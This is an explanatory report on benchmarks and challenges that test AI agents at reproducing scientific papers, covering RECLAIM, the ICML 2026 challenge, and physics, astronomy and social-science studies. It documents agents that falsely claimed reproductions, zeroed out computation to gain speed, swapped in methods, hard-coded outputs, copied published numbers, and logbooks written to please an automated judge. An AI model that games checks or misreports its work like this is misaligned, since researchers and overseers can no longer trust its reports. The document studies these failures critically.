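These figures are best read as a lower limit on what agents could do in late 2026, and they are weak evidence of how well the best agents would perform. Salunkhe's team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so Muse Spark 1.2 is the only closed model from a leading company. The other three are open models run on the team's own cluster. All four used the same simple scaffold, which the team considers fair because it favours no model. But a shared scaffold can still hold some models back, as CORE-Agent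 did with GPT-5.4 on CORE-Bench.

The hardware also made the task harder, because the cluster's processors use a different instruction set from most servers and many research packages have no prebuilt version for it. This caused five of MiniMax-M2.7's eight build failures on Run papers.

Contamination may have made reproduction easier, because all four models are newer than the papers and a fix recalled from training data would count as a reproduction. The risk is lower for Reimplement papers, whose authors released no code.

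### Claims of success

Agents filled in a readable verdict on 359 runs and claimed success on 128 of them, while the auditor confirmed 73 successes. The difference understates the number of false claims, because some agents also failed to claim successes that the auditor confirmed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 reproductions and the auditor confirmed 27, so at least eight of its successes went unclaimed. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and the auditor confirmed 10. Taking each agent's totals into account, at least 63 of the 128 claims, or about half, were false by the auditor's standard.

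Not all of these were lies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B had to measure a route-planning method with an optional step switched off. Because of a common programming error, the paper's script read the word "False" as true, so the step stayed on. The agent found the error, then wrote that the switched-off version was "exactly what I'm running" and reported success. Its result, 2.86%, matched the paper's figure for the version with the step on, while the target was 3.25%.

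Other false claims are harder to excuse. MiniMax-M2.7 had to speed up a language model by replacing some of its attention layers with an approximation that takes less compute. When the faithful version wasn't fast enough, the agent made the layers return zeros, which skips the computation. Muse Spark 1.2 had to reproduce a compressed image classifier that reached 79.01% accuracy with a new training rule. The classifier barely learned with the agent's version of the rule, so the agent used a standard rule, got 89.26% and reported that it had beaten the target by ten points. The auditor disqualified both runs.

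The closed models that RECLAIM leaves out also make false claims, at least on a related task. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions the papers' own authors had proposed. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent described work it had never done or reported numbers its own records contradicted. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

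Those rates don't carry over to reproduction. An open-ended paper makes many more claims than a reproduction of a single number, and one failed item was enough to fail the whole submission. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead over the other agents is weak evidence. But the study gives no reason to trust an agent's own account just because the agent runs on a stronger model.

### How the runs failed

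To find out what went wrong, Salunkhe and colleagues had a language model read each run's transcript and assign one main outcome. These labels are less reliable than the audit, and the team corrected or reconsidered 36 of them.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ran the right experiment but missed the threshold | 76 |
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking any part of it | 63 |
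| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong model or dataset | 38 |
| Stopped before producing a number | 31 |
| Got stuck installing software | 24 |
| Never started the experiment | 13 |
| Reported a number that came with the code | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

(One of the 73 reproductions appears under "wrong model or dataset", because the agent had measured a different released version of the model.)

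The most common mistake was to rebuild a method without comparing any part of it with the paper. In one run, the paper reported 61.4% accuracy for a simple baseline and 65.9% for the new method. MiniMax-M2.7 wrote its own baseline, which reached 54.21%, and kept building on it until its version of the full method reached only 40.82%. The low baseline was an early sign that something basic was wrong, and it would have made more sense to fix that before adding the new method.

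In the transcripts, 58 of the 73 successful runs used the authors' main script, compared with 160 of the 299 labelled failures. Part of this gap must come from the Reimplement papers, which have no such script and fail most often. Running the script unchanged isn't always enough. One paper required a setting of 0.9, but its released training script never passed the setting on, so the program silently used 0.5. Muse Spark 1.2 noticed, added the missing argument and trained with five seeds. Its average was 98.90, compared with 98.89 in the paper.

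The two stronger agents less often rebuilt a method without checking it or got stuck installing software, but they measured the wrong model or dataset about as often as the weaker ones. Some of these errors were partly the authors' fault, because for seven papers a released model's description or settings file contradicted the paper.

Agents rarely ran out of computing time. Failed runs used an average of 29% of their budget, but the budgets were generous. The team's estimates for the 100 experiments add up to 45% of the total budget, so even an agent that ran everything correctly would have left much of it unused.

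On the 12 most expensive papers, though, the estimated costs come to 56% of the budget and the agents spent only 6%, so they can't have run most of those experiments in full. Only one of the 48 attempts succeeded, and a bigger budget would not have helped, since the agents left most of theirs unspent. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that expensive papers are also more complicated, because they more often require full training.

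### The near misses

RECLAIM's most important limit is that the team can't tell why agents missed the threshold in 76 runs where they ran the right experiment. The agent, the paper or chance could be to blame for each miss, and the team can't separate these explanations because nobody reproduced the papers by hand on the same cluster.

It isn't always clear from the logs why a result differs from the paper's, as in one of MiniMax-M2.7's runs. The paper reports about 46% accuracy on maths word problems for a model trained to reason in fewer steps. The agent used the authors' code with their recommended settings and got 39%. It used a single seed and decided against another experiment, although it had 31 of its 32 hours left. The authors' test file had 200 problems, while the paper mentions 300. The gap could be due to chance, the different test set or a flaw in the original result. The auditor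 called the run faithful and scored it 6, "partial".

The 76 near misses outnumber the 73 successes the auditor confirmed. If all of them were the paper's fault or bad luck, the agents would have done their job in about 37% of runs instead of 18%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. Like CORE-Bench, RECLAIM can't reward an agent for correctly finding that a paper's result doesn't hold, since such a run scores at most 7.

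Salunkhe's team explains that reproducing the papers by hand would take too much work, and that it would be difficult to confirm with every paper's authors what they had intended. An easier first step would be to rerun the 76 finished experiments with several seeds. That would show which misses were due to chance, so people would only need to investigate the rest.

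## The ICML 2026 reproduction challenge: thousands of attempts, one automated judge

RECLAIM's team couldn't explain its near misses, partly because each agent had tried each paper only once. A public challenge held from 15 July to 2 August 2026 collected far more attempts, often several on the same paper. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets, ran it with alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. Anyone could pick a paper from that year's ICML, point a coding agent at it and publish a record of the attempt, called a logbook.

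*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, the organisers' report by Abubakar Abid, reports 1,221 participants and 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. Nobody could read them all in the time available, so one language model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, graded them.

### One page per claim

The organisers supplied a list of claims for each paper, usually five or six. According to *Active judge merge*, a note in one participant's logbook, they kept two such lists. Where the two overlapped, the judge used the one that tied each claim to a particular theorem, figure or section. For a paper on algorithms that use predictions, one claim is that the new algorithm did 1.8 to 4.4 times better than classical ones in tests on a problem about buying parking permits. Another is a theorem about how little certain solutions change when the problem changes slightly.

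An agent can reproduce a measurement by running the experiment, but unless it checks the proof, it can test a theorem only on examples. Those examples can refute the theorem but can't prove it, so "verified" means less for a theorem tested this way than for a measurement.

Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide written for the agents, calls for one logbook page per claim. Agents run their experiments through Trackio, a tracking tool that records the exact command, the scripts, the output and the running time. They also have to publish a bundle of their scripts, settings, logs and results. This is a good record of the runs an agent chose to log, but entrants didn't have to publish the full trace of the agent's session, so a reader often couldn't tell whether the agent had left out runs that went badly.

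The organisers fixed the claims, but each entrant decided what would count as a test of them. RECLAIM's targets, by contrast, specify a dataset, a metric and a threshold.

### Two points for a firm answer

The rules, published by Hugging Face (2026), give each claim in a logbook up to two points.

| Verdict | What the logbook contains | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | a full reproduction of the claim | 2 |
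| Falsified | a full test that contradicts the claim | 2 |
| Toy | a test at reduced scale or scope, such as a subset of the data or a much weaker model | 1 |
| Inconclusive | nothing that settles the claim | 0 |

An entrant could replace a paid model with a similar open one and still earn full marks, as long as the model wasn't the paper's own contribution and the entrant explained the swap in the logbook. This made expensive papers more affordable to reproduce, but a claim about an AI system can depend on the model it uses.

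The challenge rewarded falsifying a result as much as verifying it, which corrects a weakness of CORE-Bench and RECLAIM, where an agent can't get full marks for finding that a result doesn't hold. But an honest "we couldn't tell" earned nothing, the same as not trying, so entrants had a reason to present weak evidence as a firm answer. One entry, *Independent reproduction logbook*, describes its pages as "judge-facing" and reports only verified or falsified outcomes.

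Until the deadline, entrants could also revise a logbook and have it graded again, which let them learn what the judge rewarded. One participant's agent worked from a list of features that had earned high marks on earlier logbooks, and used a script to predict the judge's verdicts before publishing. Much of the list was good practice, such as including a control that ought to fail. Writing a logbook this way may well improve the science, but it also makes the grade weaker evidence of the logbook's quality.

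The ranking added up points across all of an entrant's logbooks, with one logbook per paper. In a reply to a post by the provisional runner-up, ProCreations, a reader rebuilt the top of the leaderboard from the challenge's public files:

| Entrant | Logbooks | Verified | Falsified | Toy | Inconclusive | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 363 | 1,770 | 160 | 3 | 8 | 3,863 | 3,882 |
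| Second | 352 | 1,614 | 267 | 43 | 18 | 3,805 | 3,884 |

The leader and runner-up together produced more than a tenth of all the logbooks. The leader averaged 19 finished logbooks a day, too many for one person to think hard about each paper. The leader earned 99.5% of the available points and the runner-up 98.0%, so the judge rarely found their evidence insufficient. They may have been very good, chosen papers that were easy to test, or learned to write for the judge, but the leaderboard doesn't show which. The organisers planned to review the top logbooks by hand before awarding prizes, including one for the best falsification.

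### Falsifying a claim without repeating the experiment

Some of the runner-up's falsifications needed no experiment. *Falsification logbook* marks all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning as false after a few seconds of arithmetic on the paper's tables. One claim is that scores on a group of tasks fall by 45% as the tasks get harder, but the logbook calculates from the paper's data that they fall by 26 points, or 35%. Catching such errors is useful, and peer reviewers rarely have time to do it. But the check only tests whether the paper's claims match its tables, not whether rerunning the experiment would reproduce the numbers in them.

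The paper examined in *Reproduction logbook* claims that rewarding a language model during training for the steps of its reasoning, as well as the answer, both reduces shortcuts and improves reasoning. In one of the paper's released tables, on hard problems, the rate of shortcuts falls from 0.46 to 0.38 or 0.25, depending on the version. But the share of problems the model solves at least once in 128 tries also falls, from 0.428 to 0.031 or 0.007. The verdict "falsified" is logically correct because the claim requires both improvements, but a reader who saw only the verdict wouldn't know that the part about shortcuts had held up.

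A falsified claim may not be the paper's fault. *Reproducibility logbook* falsifies a claim on the grounds that the formula in the challenge's list differs from the one in the paper's main theorem. If that is right, the mistake is in the list, but the board would record it against the paper.

### Five maths problems as evidence

Some entrants ran an experiment that had almost nothing to do with the paper. One participant's logbook covers AgentSelect, a dataset for recommending AI agents to users. One of the paper's five claims is that the dataset contains 111,179 queries and 107,721 agents, which a reproducer could check by counting. The participant instead gave five maths problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. The model solved four, and the participant recorded this as "directionally consistent" with all five claims, including the one about the dataset's size.

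In another logbook, the same participant applied the same test to *The Flexibility Trap*, which won one of the two Outstanding Paper Awards for regular papers (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*). The paper is about diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a text in any order, but Haiku is not a diffusion model. As evidence for a claim about what happens inside such models when the reasoning reaches a fork, the logbook reports that Haiku's four correct answers averaged 80 words more than its one wrong answer. In a further logbook, on a method for handling long texts, Haiku solved three of ten maths problems, and a second try at each did not help.

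The participant labelled every claim in the first two logbooks "toy" and estimated a score of five points out of ten for each, with two points for the last logbook. These labels and scores are the participant's, not the judge's. The rules list proxy tasks as earning a toy verdict, but the guide allows them only when the real set-up is unavailable or infeasible. In at least one other logbook, the judge marked a claim inconclusive because no experiment had tested it, so these submissions may have earned nothing. If the judge accepted them, five maths problems earned as much as fully reproducing two and a half claims.

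### The results

Abid reports that the judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and participants fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers, and independent teams got conflicting results on 242 of them. Many of the remaining claims were inconclusive because the authors hadn't released what a reproducer needed or the tests were too small.

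Abid's total of 35,908 claims averages 16 per paper, but the top two entrants averaged between five and six per logbook. The total probably includes repeat counts of claims tested in several logbooks, or claims from papers that nobody tried.

Limited funding explains part of the shortfall. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), the launch page, offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 applicants, or $15,000 in all. Shortly before the deadline, SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, published an audit of the 168 papers ICML had chosen for oral presentation. Its agents ran the experiments and compared the output with the papers. The median cost of fully reproducing one paper was about $8,900, and 17 papers cost more than $100,000, according to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.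 At that median, the challenge's entire credit budget would have paid for fewer than two papers, although many participants used their own machines.

SAI's agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight papers. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), an article on AI audits of published research, calls the challenge's outcome similarly discouraging, but that reads too much into the 12% full-reproduction rate. A paper could miss full reproduction because nobody had the hardware for its last claim, so many of the other 88% may have sound results.

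The 23% is also hard to interpret because it depends on how many people tried each paper. There were about three logbooks per paper. Suppose every paper had exactly three, no paper contained an error, and 8% of logbooks wrongly falsified something. The chance that a paper had no falsified claims would be 0.92³, or 78%, so 22% of papers would have a falsified claim even though all of them were right. The real rate of wrong falsifications is unknown, and some of the errors that participants found were real. But even if the papers stayed the same, more attempts would raise both this percentage and the share of papers with at least one verified claim.

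### One corollary, opposite verdicts

The reader who rebuilt the leaderboard also found 405 claims that the judge had marked verified in one logbook and falsified in another. They were spread over 240 papers, close to Abid's count of 242. Of the runner-up's 267 falsifications, 142 were of identically worded claims that another entrant had verified.

One of them is Corollary 5.6 of a paper that Tang, another participant who worked on it, lists as *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers*. A learning rate sets how far a neural network's weights move at each training step, and the paper asks how to set it for different layers. The corollary covers a balanced setting, for values of a parameter α up to and including 2/3. Two entrants tested it:

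| | Runner-up | Other entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Values of α | 2/3 | 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5, plus 0.66 |
| Network widths | 60 | 3 |
| Finding | the balanced setting is a local maximum, which contradicts the corollary | the corollary holds, apart from a miss at 0.66, put down to slow convergence |
| Verdict | falsified | verified |

Both entrants may have measured correctly. To see how, take an invented formula in which the corollary needs a certain curvature to be positive in wide networks, and the curvature is

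(2/3 − α) − 1/w

where w is the network's width. At α = 0.5, the curvature is positive for any width above 6. At α = 0.66, it turns positive only above a width of 150, so a test on narrower networks fails in a way that looks like slow convergence. At α = 2/3, the first term vanishes and the curvature is −1/w, which is negative at every width. The corollary would then be true for every α below 2/3 and false at 2/3 itself, and the authors could correct it by changing "up to and including" to "below". The paper's real formula may be different, but this one fits what both entrants saw.

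The runner-up ran the better test. The corollary includes the endpoint, so a failure there refutes it as written, even if it holds at four points further inside the range. If the runner-up's calculation is right, the verdict "verified" misses a real error, but "falsified" doesn't show that the error may affect only a single point.

The verdicts conflict because the judge graded each logbook separately, not because of random variation. The same model weighed the evidence in each logbook, as instructed, and never had to reconcile the two. Each verdict therefore describes one logbook, and a paper has as many verdicts on each claim as it has logbooks. If the judge had read all the logbooks on a claim together, it could have reported that the corollary held inside the range and failed at the end. Even without that, the 405 conflicting claims are few enough for human reviewers to check, and probably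 a better place to look for errors than a random sample.

### Checking the falsifications

The organisers did not take the judge's falsifications at face value. On review, Abid reports, some of the claimed falsifications turned out to be wrong themselves. Others survived, and the confirmed problems were of several kinds:

- A theorem about robustness was flawed.
- Counterexamples to a claim appeared only late in a run, so short experiments had missed them.
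- The theory in one paper analysed one loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce), while the code used another.
- Padding tokens, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long, had distorted an evaluation.

A grader who compares a reproduced number with a reported one would probably miss most of these. For example, rerunning the authors' code would repeat the padding error. A reproducer with little computing time would stop before reaching the late counterexamples and report that the claim held.

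The organisers also wrote to authors about the findings, and several had confirmed them and begun corrections by the time of Abid's report. This is the strongest evidence from the challenge, because authors have every reason to defend their papers and don't depend on the judge. The confirmations show that agents can find real errors in papers that passed peer review, but not how many of the remaining falsifications are right, since the confirmed cases are not a random sample.

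Abid concludes that agents can help reproduction keep up with the growing number of papers, but still need people to spot flawed assumptions, interpret long-run behaviour and assess results that aren't numbers. Hugging Face froze every verdict on the leaderboard at the deadline, so a claim may still appear there as falsified even if a reviewer later showed that the paper was right.

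## Astronomy, physics and social science: when a matching number is not enough

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, had AI agents analyse one set of stars in twelve ways to measure the width of the same cloud of stars. All twelve analyses looked reasonable on paper, but their answers ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). Only one matched the published value of about 2.70.

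### One cloud of stars, twelve widths

The published value comes from *The Poor Old Heart of the Milky Way* (Rix, Chandra and colleagues, 2022), which used data from the Gaia space telescope to study "metal-poor" stars near the centre of our galaxy. These stars contain few elements heavier than helium, which suggests that they formed early.

Gaia measures a star's parallax, the tiny shift in its apparent position as the Earth goes round the Sun. The distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by the parallax in milliarcseconds, so a star at the galaxy's centre, 8.2 kiloparsecs away, has a parallax of 0.122. Rix and colleagues assumed that the stars form a round cloud that thins out from the centre like a bell curve. The number of stars that Gaia should see at parallax ϖ is then

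n(ϖ) ∝ ϖ⁻⁴ × ρ(R, σ)

where ρ is the density of stars at distance R from the centre and σ is the width of the cloud. The factor ϖ⁻⁴ allows for the fact that a cone of sky takes in more space further out. The team chose the σ that best explained the measured parallaxes, which was about 2.7.

In every run, Wang's agents confirmed the main finding of Rix and colleagues, that metal-poor stars crowd towards the centre, but they could not get the numbers to agree. The paper's selection rule left them with nearly 30,000 stars, while the paper reports about 18,000 in its text and about 20,000 in a figure caption.

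Wang and colleagues then listed the choices they thought the paper left open: which of three ways to define the sample, whether to include the dusty strip of sky along the galaxy's plane, and whether to correct a known error in Gaia's parallaxes. Together these gave 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses. The team specified all twelve before running any, and did not use the published value to choose between them.

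The parallax error is small, but it matters at this distance. Gaia's parallaxes are too low by about 0.02 milliarcseconds, so a star at the galaxy's centre would have a measured parallax of 0.102 instead of 0.122 and appear to be 9.8 kiloparsecs away instead of 8.2. A model that places the cloud at 8.2 kiloparsecs would probably have to widen it to include such stars.

The agents had read the figure of 0.02 in the paper but had not used it, and they connected it with the width of the cloud only after the twelve results showed how much difference it made. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way papers compress their reasoning, so that an expert sees why a correction belongs in a calculation and an agent does not. That explanation is too generous to the agents, because Rix and colleagues write that "it matters" to apply the correction to stars this far away, in the same section as the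 fit and a few paragraphs before it. A careful reader would have ruled out the six analyses that omitted the correction.

Even the match may be a coincidence. The analysis that gave 2.70 kept the whole area of sky, but Rix and colleagues write that they modelled "the central regions less affected by dust", which sounds more like the version that leaves out the plane. They don't define those regions, so it is unclear from the text which version they used.

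A close match by coincidence would not be surprising. If twelve estimates were evenly spaced between 2.16 and 3.53, they would be about 0.12 apart, and any published value in that range would lie within about 0.06 of one of them. RECLAIM's 5% rule would pass two of the twelve. An agent that tried many analyses and reported only the closest would appear to have reproduced the paper, even if it had not found the paper's method.

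The eleven misses are also weak evidence against the paper. The furthest was 31% too high, but that width is still less than half the Sun's distance from the Galactic centre, so the finding of a compact central population still holds. An agent that ran only one of these analyses would have reported a failed reproduction, and a grader with a numerical target would have agreed.

### Gaps in 11 of 13 Nature papers

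To see whether other papers leave such choices open, Wang's team had agents work through 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*, all with public data and widely accepted conclusions. Two models examined each paper, and a human expert reviewed their findings. In 11 of the 13, the team found at least one gap that forced a reproducer to make their own choice.

Some of these gaps would stop anyone from reproducing the result. One paper on two very distant galaxies omits the software version and settings used to measure their shapes. A cosmology paper gives the number of simulated samples for one test as 330 in the text, and as 1,000 and 200 in two parts of a figure. Others are trivial. One is about the meaning of "1,0243", which is almost certainly 1024³ with the superscript lost in text extraction. Several are about the lack of a stated tolerance for reproducing a paper, though hardly any paper states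 one.

Wang and colleagues warn that their list is not a list of errors and that some entries come from faulty text extraction. They did not count items they could not confirm. But a single gap was enough to put a paper among the 11, and the team measured how the gaps affected a result only in the star cloud case. The audit is good evidence that papers rarely specify an analysis completely, but weaker evidence that the omissions change the results. PaperBench avoided much of this problem by asking authors to fill the gaps in an addendum.

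The study has placeholders instead of the models' names and settings, the number of runs and the link to the code, so nobody can repeat the audit or check whether a stronger model would have noticed the parallax correction.

### PRBench: targets that experts have already reached

A benchmark's builders can remove some of this doubt by reproducing each result themselves first. Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this for the 30 physics papers in *PRBench*, which rely on simulation or heavy computation. The papers came from more than 20 research groups at Peking University and cover 11 subfields by the team's count, though their table lists 13. For each paper, an expert wrote a program that reproduced the main figures and tables, and another expert checked it. RECLAIM's builders had no such reproductions, so they couldn't tell whether a near miss was the paper's fault.

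The agent gets the paper and a description of the files it must produce. It has to write all the code itself and run it within a time limit of between 13 minutes and six hours, depending on the task. It submits its results as tables of numbers, because models often misread plots. A grading agent compares them with the expert's numbers, using a tolerance set for each task that is looser for simulations with random choices. It also reads the code and gives four marks, which combine as follows:

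score = 0.05 × method + 0.30 × code + 0.60 × data + 0.05 × completeness

The best agent, GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, scored 34% overall, with 78% for understanding the method, 43% for the code, 21% for the data and 92% for completeness. The other five agents scored between 18% and 29% overall. Qiu's team counted a run as a full reproduction only if all four marks were above 90%, and no agent achieved this on any paper in three attempts per paper. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

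PRBench gives more than half the weight to the numbers, so it is much harder than PaperBench to pass with plausible code. An agent could still score 40% with every number wrong.

One nuclear physics task shows how a wrong method can produce some right answers. The paper's equations describe a nucleus in which the forces on each particle depend on how all the others are arranged. The agent solved a simpler problem with fixed forces. Its binding energies and nuclear radii were reasonably close, but its energies for individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, far outside the tolerance of 0.5 million. If the expert had asked only for binding energies and radii, the attempt might have passed. A target that depends heavily on the difficult step protects well against accidental matches, but choosing one requires knowing the physics.

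In another task, the agent's simulation never did the main part of the calculation, so its plotting scripts drew curves from simple formulas with hard-coded constants. Agents did this in several tasks, although the instructions forbade it. Their files had the right format, and only a comparison with the expert's numbers showed that some of the values were wrong by orders of magnitude.

Some failures had more to do with what the papers left out. Physicists often don't report their starting values, grid spacing or rule for stopping a calculation, and the agents filled these in with the most common choice. One agent misread the symbol k in a paper on quarks as a parameter that modern software calls κ. Qiu and colleagues tried to choose papers with detailed methods, but the specialists who wrote the reference programs would know which choices their field usually makes. The scores therefore depend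 partly on whether an agent shares that background knowledge.

### Rebuilding social science results without the code

Much of quantitative social science rests on regression coefficients, which estimate how much an outcome changes with some other factor. Each has a standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can reproduce these numbers by writing the analysis code themselves in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*. They used 48 economics and political science papers whose results the Institute for Replication, a network of researchers, had already confirmed by running the papers' original code.

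A language model turned each paper into a description of its methods and a set of blank results tables. The agents received these and the original data, but not the paper, its results or its code. They wrote a program to fill in each table. An ordinary program then compared their results with the 5,149 coefficients in the originals.

The share of coefficients with the right sign ranged from 75% to 91%, depending on the agent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. The same model, GPT-5.4, came first in the OpenCode scaffold and last in a simpler one called mini-SWE-agent. The team also counted how many coefficients satisfied

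|new coefficient − original coefficient| ≤ 1.96 × original standard error

The best agent scored just over 80% on distance, and the worst scored more than 50%. All these figures leave out coefficients that an agent never produced. The best agent produced 86% of the coefficients, so counting the missing ones as misses would reduce its scores to roughly 78% for signs and 70% for distance.

The distance test is lenient for reproductions. A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary across new samples, but a reproduction uses the same data as the original, so a correct reimplementation should give almost exactly the same estimate. Suppose a paper reports a coefficient of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.09. The ratio is 2.2, above the usual cut-off of 1.96, so the effect is statistically significant. A reproduced coefficient of 0.10 is only 1.1 standard errors away, so it passes.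 But if its standard error is also 0.09, the effect is no longer significant, and the reproduction passes despite contradicting the paper's conclusion.

Kohler's team also graded each number by its percentage error, which is stricter. A number within 2% earned an A, one within 20% earned a B, and one with the wrong sign earned an E. The best agents averaged an A on about a quarter of tables, and an A or B on about 60%.

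Luck played a part here too. In one study, the data identified political parties by number, and the paper didn't explain which number meant the Democrats. One agent assumed 100 and got a C for the table, while another correctly assumed 200 and got a B. The second agent may have studied the data more carefully or just guessed better.

Kohler and colleagues tested how stable the results were by having two of the agents repeat 20 of the papers twice more. Most tables got similar grades each time, but values of the same coefficient from two runs by the same agent differed by more than 1.96 standard errors in 25% to 32% of cases.

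### Rerunning the authors' code

Agents do much better when they have a paper's code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, a study led by Meysam Alizadeh of the University of Oxford, tested them on 221 questions about 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Alizadeh's team ran each paper's code three times by hand and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. They also removed author names, titles and saved results so that the agents couldn't look up the answers.

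In 89 questions, the agent must give an estimate to a stated number of decimal places, with no credit for a close value or for the right sign alone. Another 29 ask whether an effect is statistically significant, yes or no, and most of the rest are about plots. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the questions correctly, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1% correctly. Claude Code got every question right for 78.0% of papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%. Codex gave no answer to 17.8% of the questions, often because of a missing package or a file path that existed only on the author's computer.

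The team also tested Claude Code and Codex on the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench. Both got everything right when they could see the papers' titles and authors, but without them Claude Code fell to 88.9% and Codex to 76.5%. The agents may therefore have got some answers right by recognising the paper, although Codex also left more tasks unfinished without that information.

Ten of the 221 questions have no answer because the data is not public, and the correct reply is "No Data". Claude Code and Codex both gave that reply every time. When the team added the published paper to the files, Claude Code's score on these ten questions dropped to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents sometimes copied the published number. Their overall scores rose slightly with the paper, so a reader who saw only those scores would miss the problem.

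Alizadeh's team then told the agents to look for defensible analyses that came closest to the published results. On the ten questions, Claude Code scored 70.0% and Codex 60.0%. The team concludes that this wording made both agents less honest about missing data. But the agents also had the paper in this test, and only Codex did worse than it had with the paper alone.

### Being right by reporting failure

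Those ten questions are a small part of the benchmark. CORE-Bench excludes irreproducible papers altogether, and all 48 of Kohler's papers reproduce.

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) deliberately includes claims that failed to replicate. Each of its 39 tasks is a replication, meaning that it tests a published claim on new data instead of reproducing the original result. The claims come from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which teams of researchers retested findings from the social and behavioural sciences. Each team wrote down its criteria for success in advance, and the new data met them for 20 claims but not for the other 19.

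An agent reads the paper, searches the web for suitable data, plans an analysis, runs it and gives a verdict on the paper's claim. The benchmark supplies the right data after the search, so that a bad search doesn't affect the later steps. In the main tests it also supplies code. The claim passes if the new effect is statistically significant and follows the same pattern as the original. The agent scores a point if its verdict agrees with the human team's.

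GPT-5 agreed on 30 of the 39 claims (77%), o3 on 26, GPT-4o on 24 and GPT-5-mini on 19. Always answering "criteria met" would have agreed on 20. With so few claims, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from about 62% to 87%. All four models are more than a year old. The Center for Open Science, the nonprofit that leads the project, says in its post *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) that the claims include some that fail so that agents have to recognise when a result doesn't hold.

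An agent can also report failure correctly by luck. A botched analysis will usually find no significant effect, so an agent that scrambled its data would answer "criteria unmet" almost every time and agree with the human teams on about 19 claims. In one run, an agent translated a program from R into Python and loaded the wrong data file, which had a similar name. The program ran without errors, and the agent reached the wrong verdict. If the human team had reached the opposite verdict, the agent would have earned the point despite its mistake. Nguyen and colleagues partly guard against this by also grading the intermediate steps, with 3,128 checks in all.

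### How much of the check needs an expert?

These cases might suggest that checking a social science result takes expert judgement that no automated predicate can capture. But all three social science studies wrote down such predicates:

| | Kohler and colleagues | SocSci-Repro-Bench (Alizadeh's team) | ReplicatorBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent starts from | methods description and original data | original code and data | paper, new data and usually code |
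| Size | 48 papers | 54 papers, 221 questions | 39 claims |
| Sign | must match the original | no separate credit | must follow the original pattern |
| Coefficient | distance in standard errors and per cent | exact to the stated decimals | size does not decide the verdict |
| Significance | p-values graded as numbers | 29 yes-or-no questions | must be significant at the 5% level |

Experts still chose the papers, confirmed which results were stable and, for ReplicatorBench, set the criteria for each claim before they analysed the new data. After that, checking a number or a yes-or-no verdict took no further judgement.

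Agreement was much lower wherever somebody had to interpret an agent's work. For ReplicatorBench, three people with research experience graded the same 128 steps, and their Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.59. Grades from GPT-4o, the benchmark's LLM judge, correlated with theirs at 0.66. GPT-5's grades correlated with theirs at 0.53 and with GPT-4o's at 0.40. Answers differed even when the task was only to extract the main facts from a paper. On a scale of 0 to 100, one person's answers scored 71 when the judge compared them with those of two colleagues, and GPT-5's scored 64.

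Kohler's team had a similar experience when a language model tried to explain why results differed. People checked a sample of 53 differences that the model had flagged between the agents' work and the originals, and confirmed that 49 were meaningful. They accepted the model's explanation, such as an agent's mistake or an unclear paper, for only 33 of those 49, were unsure about ten and rejected six.

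Experts are therefore most useful for deciding what to compare and for working out why a result didn't match. But they don't agree with each other often enough for one expert's grade to settle a disputed case.

The Center for Open Science is developing a benchmark to test whether agents handle different, equally justifiable analyses of the same data consistently and transparently. For a result like the width of the star cloud, such a benchmark could reward an agent for reporting the whole range from 2.16 to 3.53 and explaining which choices caused it.

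## Papers written by agents: tracing each number to the run that produced it

The benchmarks described so far compare an agent's result with a number that somebody else obtained. When an agent does its own research and writes the paper, no such number exists. A checker can still test whether the agent's code, files and logs support the numbers in its paper. A number's provenance is the recorded link from that number to the run and files that produced it.

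Tracing a number to its run is in one respect easier than reproducing it, because the number in the paper should match the agent's result file exactly, apart from rounding. Nobody has to decide how much variation between seeds to allow. But the checker needs the files, and most of the research systems that Ding and colleagues examined came with neither seeds nor traces.

### From a table cell to a command

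Suppose a table in an agent's paper lists 84.2% accuracy, averaged over three seeds, for its new method of identifying birds in photographs. A full check traces that number back through four links.

1. From the table cell to a result file. The checker looks for an entry that rounds to 84.2% and whose label fits the cell: the new method, the bird photographs, the mean over seeds.
2. From the result file to a log. The log of the run that wrote the file should show three accuracies. If they are 0.829, 0.841 and 0.856, their mean is 0.842, which matches the table.
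3. From the log to a command. The command that started the run should use the new method, the three seeds and the training time given in the paper.
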